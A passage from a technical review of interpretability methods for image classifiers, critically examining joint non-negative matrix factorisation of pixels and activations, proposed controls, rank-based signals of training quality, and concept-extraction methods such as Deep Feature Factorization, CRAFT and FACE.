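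If a trained network scores better than all of B untrained ones, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 untrained networks are enough to get below 0.05. Analysing all 20 would take at most five hours, at under 15 minutes each. The paper also suggests using partly trained networks, which could show when a factor appears during training. It suggests randomly rotating the activations too, but this doesn't suit NMF because rotation creates negative numbers.

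An analyst can also randomise the explanation method instead of the network. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Sparse autoencoders are small networks trained to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. Autoencoders with some components restricted to random or nearly random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a separate test on artificial data with known features, three of four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

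Both experiments could be adapted to joint factorisation. An analyst could fix every O_j at random non-negative values, fit only P_i and F, and check whether the factors can be named as convincingly as before. The analyst could also run the algorithm on data generated from known P_i, O_j and F to see how many of the true factors it recovers.

### Other controls

Several other checks would help separate the network's contribution from that of the images:

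| Control | Result that would count against a factor | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Factorise the pixels only | The same factor appears | The factor disappears |
| Factorise the activations only | The factor disappears | The same factor appears |
| Use an untrained network | The factor is just as specific | The factor is less specific or disappears |
| Shuffle the image order in the activation matrices | The error hardly rises | The error rises sharply |
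| Predict activations for new images | The prediction is no better than the average activation | The prediction is clearly better |
| Remove the factor's pattern from a layer | Accuracy stays the same, or drops equally for all classes | Accuracy drops mainly for the factor's classes |

For the runs that change the data or the network, the analyst needs to match the new factors with the old ones, and can do so by comparing rows of F. Each row gives weights for the same images, so two rows with a cosine similarity near 1 describe nearly the same group of images.

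Saini and Papalexakis's activations-only run partly supplies one of these controls. The leading classes of one factor are CIFAR-100's five classes of people. In the later group-sparse run with pixels, one factor's leading classes are woman, man, camel and girl, and another factor combines girls, lions and boys. So the pixels were not needed to group the classes of people. But the network had no single class covering all people during training. It may have grouped them using features it learned for other classes, or because the photographs look alike. Repeating the analysis on an untrained network would help to distinguish these explanations.

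Shuffling keeps the patterns within each block but breaks the link between an image's pixels and its activations. In the earlier worked example with two pixels, two neurons and four images, two factors fitted everything exactly. If images 2 and 3 swap places in the neuron table only, the data become

$$
D=\begin{pmatrix}2&2&0&0\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1&0\\0&3&0&3\end{pmatrix}
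$$

and an exact fit now needs four factors. If shuffling real data made little difference, the factors would probably be describing pixels and activations separately. A rise in error would be weaker evidence, because even an untrained network computes its activations from the pixels and so links the two. Shuffling only within classes would be more demanding, since every image would then receive activations from another image of the same class. If the error barely changed, the link between pixels and neurons would consist of little more than class membership.

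To test predictions, the analyst keeps P_i and O_j fixed, estimates the weights of a new image from its pixels d_i alone, and uses them to predict each layer's activations:

$$
\hat f=\arg\min_{f\ge0}\sum_i\|d_i-P_if\|^2,\qquad \hat a_j=O_j\hat f
$$

Predicting activations for images outside the 3,000-image probe set tests whether the link between pixel patterns and neurons holds beyond that set. Random filters could also produce a link that generalises, so the prediction error needs to be compared with that for an untrained network, with each error expressed as a fraction of the variation in that network's activations.

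None of these runs shows whether the network uses a factor. To test that, the analyst has to change the activations and observe the output. For an image with weight f_r on factor r, the analyst could replace the layer's activations a with max(0, a − f_r o_r), where o_r is the factor's column of O_j, and then run the rest of the network. In a ResNet, the change has to come after a skip connection has rejoined the main path, or the original activations will bypass it. If removing the tree factor made the network worse at recognising trees but not people, and removing an equally large random pattern did not, the network would appear to rely on the tree factor's activation pattern. Unchanged accuracy would be harder to interpret because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes, other pathways in a network can compensate for the part that was removed.

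## Factorisation error as a sign of how well a network was trained

In their 2018 papers, Saini and Papalexakis claimed that the activations of a badly trained network take fewer factors to approximate than those of a well-trained one. Since the factorisation uses no labels, its error could then show which of two networks works better on unlabelled images.

### Two ways to train a network badly

Saini and Papalexakis weakened the training of their two-layer digit network by withholding either some of the training images or some of the digits. They trained each network for only one epoch, a single pass through its training images.

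| Experiment | Training images | Accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Less data | 25% | 83% |
| | 50% | 89% |
| | 75% | 93% |
| | 100% | 95% |
| Fewer digits | only 0 | 9% |
| | 5 to 9 | 47% |
| | 0 to 4 | 50% |
| | all digits | 93% |

They factorised the pixels and activations of each network using 10 to 50 factors. Networks trained on less data had lower error at every number of factors, and networks trained on fewer digits also had lower error. A modified AlexNet, a larger convolutional network, showed the same pattern on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The second 2018 paper reports consistent results for VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, but gives no figures.

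Saini and Papalexakis also plotted the largest singular values of each layer's activations. These plots are more direct evidence about the network, because they don't involve the pixels or the non-negativity constraint. The networks differed clearly in the second layer, and Saini and Papalexakis concluded that a poorer network maps the images into a space with far fewer dimensions.

The last network in each experiment was trained for one epoch on all the data, but one reached 95% accuracy and the other 93%. That gap is as large as the one between training on 75% and 100% of the data. The papers mention no repeated runs, so chance may account for part of the ordering.

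The second experiment also varies the task more than the quality of the training. The network was trained only on the digits 0 to 4, which make up about half the test images, so an accuracy of 50% is close to the best it could achieve. It had learned those five digits well and had fewer classes to separate.

### Why a better network might need more factors

The digit network computes each class score as a weighted sum of the second layer's activations. The convolutional layers therefore have to arrange the images so that these sums can separate the classes. Saini and Papalexakis reason that a well-trained network spreads the images over more dimensions to do this.

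In the second paper, Saini and Papalexakis add that the number of factors should reflect the complexity of what the network has learned, and that one factor is enough for a linear relationship. The example is wrong. A layer that simply copies the pixels is linear, but one factor can't reproduce thousands of different digits. If A = MD for some matrix M, then

$$
\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix}D\\MD\end{pmatrix}=\operatorname{rank}(D)
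$$

A linear layer leaves the rank equal to that of the images, and only a non-linear layer can raise it. But random filters followed by a ReLU are also non-linear, so a higher rank would not show that the network had learned anything.

### The error depends on the size of the activations

The plots show the root mean squared error (RMSE) of the objective. Neither paper gives a formula or mentions dividing by the size of the activations. With M rows of pixels and neurons in total and N images, the usual definition is

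$$
\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{J}{MN}}
$$

Suppose a layer has two neurons and is shown two images. Each neuron responds with 1 to a different image and with 0 to the other. The best single factor leaves a squared error of 1 out of a total squared activation of 2, so the RMSE over the four entries is 0.5. If the neurons respond with 2 instead of 1, the squared error is 4 out of 8 and the RMSE is 1. The RMSE doubles, although the factor misses half of the total squared activation in both cases.

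An analyst could double the first-layer activations of the digit network without changing any of its predictions. Doubling the first layer's filter weights and constants doubles its output after max-pooling and ReLU. Halving the second layer's filter weights, but not its constants, then restores the original second-layer activations. The two versions give the same answer for every image but generally have different RMSEs, so the RMSE alone can't measure training quality.

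The same problem arises if the analyst counts how many factors it takes to reach a fixed error. Suppose one layer has singular values 8, 4, 2 and 1, and another has 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. The first layer needs two factors to bring the squared error of a singular value decomposition below 6, and the second needs one, although the only difference is that its singular values are half as large. Saini and Papalexakis plotted their singular values on a logarithmic scale, where a change in size moves the whole curve up or down and a change in dimension alters its shape. They don't discuss which of these changes they found.

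Smaller activations could plausibly explain the lower errors. Networks usually start with small random weights, and training on class labels favours large differences between class scores, which larger activations can help to produce. A network whose training stops early may therefore have smaller activations. The papers don't report the size of the activations.

Dividing each layer's squared error by the sum of its squared activations would remove the effect of size, but not the effect of average activity. If a neuron outputs 10 for one image and 11 for another, and the factorisation predicts 10.5 both times, the relative error is 0.2%. If the neuron outputs 0 and 1 and the prediction is 0.5 both times, the relative error is 50%. Both predictions miss all the variation between the images. Dividing by the squared deviations from each neuron's average gives 100% in both cases, so it is the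 better measure for comparing networks.

### Less data also meant less training

The networks trained on less data also had fewer weight updates. With batches of 64 images, for example, one epoch on 25, 50, 75 and 100% of MNIST's 60,000 training images takes about 230, 470, 700 and 940 updates.

In a single epoch, these two causes are the same. If the images come in random order and the learning rate stays constant, a network trained once on a random quarter of the data is equivalent to the full-data network stopped a quarter of the way through. The first experiment therefore measures four points on the learning curve of a single epoch. It shows that the error rises early in training, but it can't show the effect of a shortage of data, because no network was trained on the same images often enough to memorise them.

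To separate the effects of the amount of data and the length of training, an analyst could train one network on 25% of the data for four epochs and another on 100% for one, so that both receive the same number of updates. If their errors matched, the original difference would come from the length of training. Training every network until its accuracy stopped improving would show whether a difference remains when training time is not limited. In the digit experiment, the network trained on five digits would need two epochs to match the number of updates, and the analyst should report its accuracy on those five digits as well as its overall accuracy.

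For each run, the analyst should report each block's error relative to its variation, and the average size of its activations. The pixels are the same for every network, and including them in a single RMSE hides which layer has changed. Several runs from different random starts would show how much of a difference is due to chance. An untrained network would also be a useful reference, because the 2018 claim implies that it should need especially few factors.

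### The proposed signal for early stopping

Early stopping ends training when the loss on held-out data stops improving, which normally requires labels for those data. Saini and Papalexakis suggest that the factorisation error could be used instead, without labels. They tracked it while training a VGG-11 whose learning rate changed at epochs 100 and 200, and report that it follows the same trend as the test loss. They also propose using it to decide when to change the learning rate and to predict when the network starts to overfit.

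Taken literally, this contradicts the digit experiments, where better networks had higher errors. Test loss falls as a network improves, so an error that follows the same trend should fall too. The two results could be compatible if "the same trend" means only that both curves change slope at the same times, for instance when the learning rate changes. The error could also rise early in training and fall later. Either way, a user would have to know which direction to expect before using the curve to decide when to stop training. The plot's title also mentions a method, "WCALS", that the paper doesn't explain, so the error may not come from the same algorithm as in the digit experiments.

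### Intrinsic dimension gives the opposite result

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, measured how many coordinates are needed to describe a layer's activations if the surface on which they lie may be curved. Their estimate uses each image's two nearest neighbours in the layer. With r₁ and r₂ as the distances to the first and second neighbour, the maximum-likelihood version is

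$$
\mu_k=\frac{r_2(k)}{r_1(k)},\qquad \hat D=\frac{N}{\sum_k\ln\mu_k}
$$

In a space with many dimensions, volume grows so quickly with distance that a point's second-nearest neighbour is only slightly farther away than its nearest. If it is typically 5% farther, the estimated dimension is about 20. Doubling all activations doubles both distances and leaves the estimate unchanged, so this measure avoids the main problem with the RMSE.

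Across 14 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, the dimension usually rose in the early layers and fell towards the output. In the last hidden layer it ranged from about 12 to 25, and networks with lower values tended to have lower test errors (correlation 0.94). A network trained on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, kept a high dimension in that layer. Lower dimension thus went with better performance, the reverse of the 2018 claim. Ansuini and colleagues also argue that ten dimensions can be enough for 1,000 classes, because ten binary choices give 1,024 combinations. By the same argument, four dimensions would be enough to distinguish ten digits.

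This doesn't directly refute Saini and Papalexakis, because data on a curved surface can need many more linear dimensions than the surface itself has. In the earlier example of a stroke in four positions, the position alone describes every image, but an exact factorisation needs four factors. Ansuini and colleagues found a similar gap in the last hidden layer of VGG-16, where the intrinsic dimension was about 18 but capturing 90% of the variance took about 200 principal components. Joint factorisation is linear, so the number of components is the closer comparison. That number varied across the layers in much the same way in untrained and trained networks, so it is a doubtful sign of training.

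Intrinsic dimension also has weaknesses. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) points out that stretching a single coordinate far enough makes the estimate fall to one, and that using a limited number of images can make the dimension appear to rise near the input.

### Neural collapse and effective rank

Towards the end of training, a classifier's activations may even be expected to approach a low rank. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) describes how the last layer's activations for each class contract towards their class average when training continues after the network classifies every training image correctly. This process is called neural collapse. If the collapse is complete and there are K classes, K factors reproduce that layer exactly, because each factor can be one class's average and each image needs only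 its own class's factor.

The digit networks were far from this stage after one epoch. Joint factorisation also uses held-out images, and *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse in the same way on test images. In several other settings, stronger collapse on the training images accompanied worse test performance. A low rank on the training set therefore does not guarantee a good network either.

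Other researchers use effective measures of rank, which count dimensions according to how much they contribute. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, uses

$$
D_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i\lambda_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}
$$

where the λ's are the variances along the principal components, after subtracting each neuron's average. Nine equal variances give 9, and one dominant variance gives a value close to 1. Multiplying all activations by the same number changes nothing.

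In 52 networks trained on ImageNet, Yadav found that a higher effective dimension in the last layer correlated with higher accuracy. After controlling for network size, the correlation was 0.67 on ImageNet and 0.75 on CIFAR-10 photographs. More accurate networks also reduced the dimension more between the first and last layers. These findings are compatible because a network that goes from 100 dimensions to 10 compresses more than one that goes from 30 to 6, but still ends with more dimensions.

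Yadav also trained 11 networks on CIFAR-10. The closest test of the 2018 claim is a pair of ResNet-18s. One has 94.4% accuracy and an effective dimension of 4.1, and the other has 91.8% accuracy and an effective dimension of 3.2. The second is labelled "LR", which suggests a different learning rate. The result agrees with Saini and Papalexakis, but it comes from only one pair.

*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that effective rank falls sharply during training, after a short initial phase, in fully connected networks on MNIST and ResNets on CIFAR-10. Its measure multiplies the activations by quantities that depend on the weights, so it depends on scale. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) measured the effective rank of the average class scores and found that lower ranks generally went with poorer generalisation. But networks with random weights could generalise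 poorly despite a high rank, and collapsed networks generalised best despite having a low rank.

### Why the direction can change

These results are easier to reconcile if training moves the classes apart in the last layer and makes the activations for images of the same class more alike. Suppose ten classes are equally far apart and all images of a class have identical activations. The variance is then equal in nine directions, and Yadav's measure gives 9.

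The effective dimension can rise or fall as a network improves. Early in training, a network may have learned only two of the nine directions that separate the classes, which gives an effective dimension of 2. As it learns to separate the remaining classes, the dimension rises towards 9. Another network may already separate all the classes but also vary within them, say along 100 further directions, each with a fifth of the variance of a class direction. Its effective dimension is (9 + 20)²/(9 + 4), or about 65. If training removes this variation, the dimension falls towards 9.

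The 2018 digit networks may have been at the stage where new class differences still added dimensions. Networks trained for hundreds of epochs are more likely to be at the stage where variation within classes shrinks. Moving from the first stage to the second could also explain an error curve that rises and then falls, but nobody has tested this explanation for joint factorisation.

Early layers can gain dimensions while the last layer loses them, and the early layers usually contribute most of an unweighted joint error. A single RMSE for the pixels and all layers could therefore rise, fall or stay the same while the last layer steadily improves.

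The training task can also reverse the relationship between factorisation error and training quality. In self-supervised learning, a network learns from images without class labels, and people later use its outputs for other tasks. If the outputs collapse into a few dimensions, they may lose information that those tasks need. *RankMe* (2022) found that a higher effective rank of the outputs, which can be computed without labels, predicted better performance on later tasks. A network that only has to choose among ten classes can safely discard much of this information.

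### Later work on how images relate to one another

Saini and Papalexakis did not retest the link between rank and training quality in their 2020 paper, although they still hoped the factors would reveal the "health of the trained network". In their later work on training, they compare relationships between images instead of counting factors.

Saini, Devineni and Papalexakis (2021), in *Subspace Clustering Based Analysis of Neural Networks*, approximated each image's activations by a weighted sum of a few other images' activations. The weights link the images in a graph, which class labels can then help to interpret. In deeper layers, images had stronger links to others of their own class. Earlier layers settled sooner during training than later ones.

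They compared every pair of convolutional layers in a 36-layer ResNet by computing the centred kernel alignment of the layers' links. They trained the network on 5, 50 or 100% of CIFAR-10 until its accuracy stopped improving, at 56, 92 and 94% respectively. With 5% of the data, the first half of the network formed two large blocks of similar layers, which broke up into smaller groups as the data increased. This design is much better than the one from 2018, because every network had time to finish learning and the comparison ignores the overall scale of the links.

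They saw a similar change while training another ResNet, as its accuracy rose from 35% after one epoch to 95% after 100. They suggest that this change could be used to tell, without labels, when training has matured. However, deeper networks also formed more blocks. VGG-16 had more blocks than VGG-11 but was more accurate, at 94% against 92%. The blocks could therefore indicate too little training, too little data or more layers than the task requires.

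In *A Case Study of Low Ranked Self-Expressive Structures in Neural Network Representations* (2025), Saini, Shiao and colleagues again rebuilt each image's activations from those of other images, but with a low-rank set of weights. They kept enough singular vectors to explain 80% of a layer's variance and gave the strongest ones nearly equal influence. They then assigned each image to the class whose images rebuilt it best. The accuracy of this assignment closely followed that of a linear classifier trained on the same layer, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.96 in networks trained with half their labels randomised. The assignment needs labels, so it can't replace the label-free test proposed in 2018.

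In most layers, networks that had memorised random labels resembled networks that generalised well. They differed mainly in the last few layers, so an error summed over the whole network could easily miss the difference. Linear methods may not detect it even in those last layers. When Saini and colleagues replaced ReLU with rational functions (ratios of polynomials), both their method and ordinary centred kernel alignment had trouble telling the two kinds of network apart.

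## Factorising the activations of a single layer to find concepts

Most researchers who apply NMF to image classifiers analyse one layer at a time and leave out the pixels. They also arrange the activations so that one factor can represent a pattern wherever it appears in an image. Some have compared their factors with object parts outlined by people, or checked whether a network makes the same predictions when the factors replace its activations. The published experiments on joint factorisation include neither kind of test.

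### Deep Feature Factorization

Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, passed a set of images through a trained network and recorded one late convolutional layer. If the layer has h × w positions and c channels, its output for one image becomes a table with one row per position and one column per channel. They stacked the tables of all n images and applied NMF:

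$$
\min_{H,\,V\ge 0}\|B-HV\|_F^2,\qquad B:\ (n\cdot h\cdot w)\times c,\quad H:\ (n\cdot h\cdot w)\times d,\quad V:\ d\times c
$$

Each row of V gives one factor's weight on every channel, and each column of H gives one factor's weight at every position of every image. The program cuts each column into n pieces, one per image, and arranges each piece as an h × w grid. The result is a heat map for each image, which the program enlarges to the size of the photograph. Because the images are stacked, a factor has the same channel weights in all of them, unlike the groups of neurons in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*.

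A layer with 2 × 2 positions and 3 channels is enough to show how this differs from joint factorisation. Suppose an animal fills the top left corner of an image, where the three channels output (2, 1, 0), and grass fills the other positions, where they output (0, 0, 1). With one row per position,

$$
B=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&0&1\\0&0&1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}=HV
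$$

The first factor's heat map is 1 in the top left corner and 0 elsewhere, and the second factor's map covers the grass. Joint factorisation unrolls the same block into one column of 12 numbers. A single factor reproduces that column exactly, so with only one image, separating the animal from the grass would not improve the fit.

If we add three images with the animal in the other three corners, one corner per image, DFF still needs only two factors, because every new row is a copy of an old one. The joint method needs four, because none of the four columns is a weighted sum of the others.

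| | Deep Feature Factorization | Joint factorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Data for the four images | 16 positions × 3 channels | 12 neurons × 4 images, plus the pixels |
| What a factor's pattern contains | 3 channel weights | 12 neuron weights, plus pixel weights |
| Description of one image | a weight for each factor at each position | one weight for each factor |
| When the animal moves | the heat map changes | the fit needs another factor |
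| Where the picture comes from | the image's own rows of H | P_i, which is the same for all images |

DFF also loses spatial information. Shuffling the rows of B leaves V unchanged, as Collins and colleagues point out, so the factorisation can't learn that a head normally sits above a body. The heat map shows the arrangement in each image, but the factorisation doesn't use it.

### Comparing heat maps with outlined parts

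Collins and colleagues tested DFF on small sets of photographs from iCoseg, a collection in which people had outlined the main object. They used the deepest convolutional layer of VGG-19. For a set showing a gymnast, one factor covered most of her body. Two factors separated her midsection from her limbs, three separated her arms from her legs, and with four the beam had its own factor. The factors also divided photographs of pyramids and the Taj Mahal into plausible parts, although neither is among the ImageNet classes the network had learned.

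They measured the match by intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. To turn each heat map into a mask for this comparison, they kept the positions above the 75th percentile of that factor's values across the whole set of images. An image without the part can therefore have an empty mask, whereas the masks of Saini and Papalexakis always keep about half the pixels.

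With one factor and an extra step that sharpens the edges of the mask, DFF scored 76% on elephants and 70% on pyramids. Both scores were higher than those of the earlier methods in the comparison, though one was only slightly higher. DFF scored 51% on the Taj Mahal, 52% on the gymnast and 62% on the Statue of Liberty, where the best earlier methods reached 91 to 94%. Collins and colleagues call DFF's performance across the five sets comparable to that of earlier methods, but it was far lower on these three. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a harder collection with 20 classes, they drew a box around each mask and found the object in 43.5% of cases, against 42.0% for the best earlier method.

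Parts were harder to find. The sharpened masks scored 45% on cow heads and 25% on cow legs, against 42% and 31% for a method trained with part outlines. On horse heads they scored 31%, against 47% for that method. ResNet-101 also scored clearly below the VGG networks, which matters for joint factorisation because its main example is a ResNet.

The results show that NMF directions in a late layer often follow an object part as it moves, but not that the network uses the part to classify the image. One of the factors for photographs of motorbikes picked out people, who appear in 60% of the photographs. A classifier could represent these people without relying on them to classify the image.

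### Memory and the link to the input

Schwalbe judges that joint factorisation takes more memory than factorising channels alone but links concepts more directly to the input, and both judgements depend on what one counts.

The first stage of the ResNet-18 for CIFAR images has 32 × 32 positions and 64 channels. With 3,000 images and 20 factors, the joint method stores about 1.37 million weights for neurons and pixels, about a thousand times as many as the 1,280 in DFF's V, so Schwalbe is right about the patterns. But the joint method describes all the images with 60,000 numbers in F, while DFF's H has about 61 million, one for each factor at each position of each image. In total, DFF stores about 43 times as many numbers as the joint method.

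An analyst can avoid most of this by keeping only V and recomputing the heat maps one image at a time. The data themselves take nearly the same space in both methods, since the pixels add only 5% to the activations of this layer. The joint method needs more memory when it includes several layers, because it needs all their activations at once.

The joint method's pictures have the full resolution of the image and contain colours, whereas a heat map from the deepest convolutional layer of VGG-19 has only 14 × 14 positions for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. Each position also depends on pixels well outside its own square, so the map shows where the layer represents the pattern but only roughly which pixels caused it.

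The joint method gives one picture for all of a factor's images, so it can't show where an object is in a particular photograph. An analyst could test this by pasting the same animal into different corners of a background. A DFF heat map should move with the animal, while the joint method's mask stays in place by construction. The evidence therefore favours the single-layer method for locating concepts. The joint picture is useful for showing what colours and brightness tend to accompany a factor.

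### From heat maps to concept vectors

Heat maps locate a factor but do not measure its effect on a prediction. To measure that effect, Ruihan Zhang and colleagues combined NMF with TCAV in Invertible Concept-based Explanations (ICE), published in 2021. They used NMF instead of example images to find the directions that TCAV tests, and called these directions non-negative concept activation vectors.

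A linear model then approximates the network's predictions from the factor weights. Multiplying the weights by V gives approximate activations that the rest of the network can process. In *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, Mutahar and Miller (2022) replaced the linear model with a decision tree, whose if-then rules show how concepts combine. They report that participants found the tree explanations easier to interpret than ICE's.

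In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) criticised ICE for finding concepts tied to a location, so that grass at the bottom of an image would count as a different concept from grass at the top. This criticism would be true of a matrix with one row per neuron, so it describes joint factorisation well, but it doesn't follow if the matrix has one row per position, as in DFF. In the 2 × 2 example, the second factor represents grass in every corner.

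CRAFT handles position by cutting images into crops. The analyst collects the images that the network assigns to a given class, correctly or not, and takes crops from them. The program enlarges each crop to the normal input size, runs it through the network, and averages each channel over all positions. NMF then approximates a matrix with one row per crop and one column per channel. To interpret a factor, a person looks at the crops with the highest weights. For the class "chain saw", these seemed to show the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks.

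If a factor mixes several concepts, the analyst can take the 10% of crops with the highest weight on it and factorise their activations in an earlier layer. Fel and colleagues argue that this helps because a classifier merges different patterns of the same class more and more towards its output. Joint factorisation shares F across layers, so one factor in a late layer can't split into several in an early layer unless the late layer's factors split too.

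### Measuring the importance of a concept

To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the factor weights by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and observes the class score. With u as an image's factor weights and m as the random multipliers, the total Sobol index of factor i is

$$
S_i=\frac{\mathbb E\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(y\mid m_s,\ s\ne i)\bigr]}{\operatorname{Var}(y)},\qquad y=h\bigl((u*m)V\bigr)
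$$

Here h is the rest of the network. The numerator is the average variation that remains when all the multipliers except m_i are fixed. If the score is 4m₁ + 2m₂, the indices are 0.8 and 0.2. If the score is m₁m₂, each factor matters only in combination with the other, and both have an index of about 0.57. The two indices sum to more than 1 because the interaction counts towards both.

This measure uses larger changes than the small step in TCAV, and it ranked concepts better in a test on more than 100,000 images. The class score fell faster when Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of Sobol index than when they removed them in order of TCAV score.

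Averaging over positions removes the heat maps that DFF provides directly. CRAFT recovers a map by calculating how changing each activation would affect the best non-negative weights, then tracing that effect back to the pixels with a method such as Grad-CAM. In one example, a network mistook an astronaut on the Moon for a shovel. The two most influential concepts looked like dirt and the trousers people wear when clearing snow. In the heat maps, the dirt concept appeared on the lunar surface and the trousers concept on the spacesuit.

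### What helped people predict the network

Fel and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people predict a network's decisions. Participants studied images with the network's predictions and explanations, then predicted its answers for new images. A utility score of 1 means they did as well as people who had seen no explanations.

| Task | Grad-CAM | ACE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a bias in a husky and wolf classifier | 1.34 | 1.15 | 1.53 |
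| Learn how a network classifies leaves | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Understand errors on red foxes and kit foxes | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

ACE is an earlier method that clusters the activations of image segments. In the first task, CRAFT raised average accuracy from about 62% to 94%. In the second, it scored only slightly higher than two simpler pixel methods, which scored 1.13. In the third, people with CRAFT explanations did worse than people with none, and no method clearly helped. Recognisable concepts can therefore help people find a simple bias without helping them understand a subtler error.

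Another experiment tested whether people recognise the factors as groups. Participants saw five crops and had to find the one that came from a different concept. Machine-learning experts succeeded in 70% of cases and non-experts in 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. For concepts refined in an earlier layer, the rates rose to 75% and 67%, but only the increase for non-experts was statistically significant.

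When asked whether a crop fit better with the refined concept or the original one, about three quarters of people chose the refined one. This is weaker evidence for the method, because a crop will often seem to fit better in a narrower group, however the group was made. The odd-one-out test would suit joint factorisation well, because it would directly check whether people see what a factor's images have in common, instead of relying on the name of a superclass.

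### Four methods in one formula

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that many of these methods minimise the same error under different restrictions. In the notation used here, they all look for a dictionary V and weights H that make HV close to B:

$$
\min_{H,V}\|B-HV\|_F^2\quad\text{with}\quad
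\begin{cases}
\text{one 1 and otherwise 0 in each row of }H & \text{(k-means)}\\
VV^\top=I & \text{(PCA)}\\
H,V\ge 0 & \text{(NMF)}\\
H=\psi(B),\ \text{at most }K\text{ non-zero weights per row} & \text{(sparse autoencoder)}
\end{cases}
$$

The function ψ is a small neural network that computes the weights. K-means can't represent a crop that contains both a wheel and a person as a combination of two concepts. PCA (principal component analysis) can, but it captures variation, so it may miss a dog's head that appears in every image of the class.

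Fel and colleagues compared the first three methods on the last layer before the class scores, using ten ImageNet classes. For a ResNet-50 they obtained:

| Measure | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Share of zero weights (higher is better) | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Difference between concepts from different subsets (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
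| Distance from real activations (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

NMF fits nearly as well as PCA, and its concepts change much less when the images change. This makes it a reasonable compromise, although k-means is the most stable. The formula also covers sparse autoencoders, and the paper shows example concepts from one, but the numerical comparison omits them, so it can't be used to rank NMF against sparse autoencoders.

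For the stability row, Fel and colleagues repeated the extraction on different subsets of the data, matched the concepts from each pair of runs and compared their directions. The same procedure would work on the columns of O_j.

They also explain why the last layer is convenient. There, the score of a class is a weighted sum of activations, y = a·w + b. If a is a sum of concepts v_i with weights u_i, then

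$$
y=b+\sum_i u_i\,(v_i\cdot w)
$$

so each concept makes an exact and separate contribution. Several common importance measures then rank the concepts in the best possible order for removing them one by one. In earlier layers the rest of the network is not linear, and no such guarantee holds. Fel and colleagues found that importance estimates generally became more reliable towards the output.

Contributions computed for each image can also show how a network makes mistakes. For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of images. Where the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, only 40% of the network's answers were correct. Joint factorisation gives no comparable result, because its weights measure how much a factor contributes to the activations, not to the answer.

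### Making the factors preserve the predictions

A small reconstruction error can still change a network's answer. Suppose a layer has activations (10, 0.2), and the score for "cat" exceeds the score for "dog" by 20a₂ − 2, where a₂ is the second activation. The difference is 2, which gives "cat" a probability of 88%. A factorisation that returns (10, 0) has a squared error of 0.04 out of a total of 100.04, but the difference becomes −2 and the probability falls to 12%. NMF can lose the second neuron's activations because they are small and add little to the reconstruction error.

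Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, therefore added the predictions to the objective:

$$
\min_{H,V\ge0}\ \tfrac12\|B-HV\|_F^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q),\qquad
p=\mathrm{softmax}(h(B)),\quad q=\mathrm{softmax}(h(HV))
$$

The softmax function turns class scores into probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and is about 1.5 in the example. The absolute differences between the two sets add up to at most √(2 KL). Lee and Seung's multiplicative updates don't handle the new term, so Bhusal and colleagues used small gradient steps and set negative entries to zero after each one.

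The tests used 25 concepts per class and images that the networks had classified correctly. Reconstructing the activations with standard NMF didn't always preserve the correct predictions. With CRAFT, a ResNet-34 kept only 40% of them for images of trains, whereas with FACE it kept all of them. On ten ImageNet classes, FACE had the highest mean squared error (0.497, against 0.451 for CRAFT and 0.296 for ICE) but the lowest KL divergence (0.220, against 0.240 and 0.359). The difference in KL divergence was larger for a MobileNetV2, with 0.221 for FACE and 0.400 for CRAFT.

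FACE is optimised partly to preserve the predictions, so some improvement was to be expected. Bhusal and colleagues obtained more independent evidence by deleting concepts in order of importance and measuring how quickly accuracy fell. On a scale where 1 is best, FACE scored 0.891 for the ResNet-34 on ImageNet, CRAFT 0.752 and ICE 0.484.

Users need to tune λ, the strength of the added term, for each data set. On ImageNet and COCO, another large image collection, a λ as small as 0.00001 helped, while values of 1,000 or more made the concepts less faithful. On a task with four attributes of faces, much larger values continued to help.

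FACE may also lose some of the interpretability that made NMF attractive. For photographs of people with grey hair, CRAFT highlighted the hair, while FACE highlighted parts of the face. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on facial features, which is possible, since grey hair and age go together. But they ran no study with people, and they say the effect of the KL term on human interpretability remains unexplored.

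Their basic check would be easy to apply to joint factorisation. The analyst would replace a layer's activations A_j with O_jF, run the rest of the network, and count how many predictions stay the same. This would be a hard test for the published setting, which uses 20 factors for photographs from 100 classes, whereas FACE and CRAFT use about 25 for a single class.

### Choosing the names first

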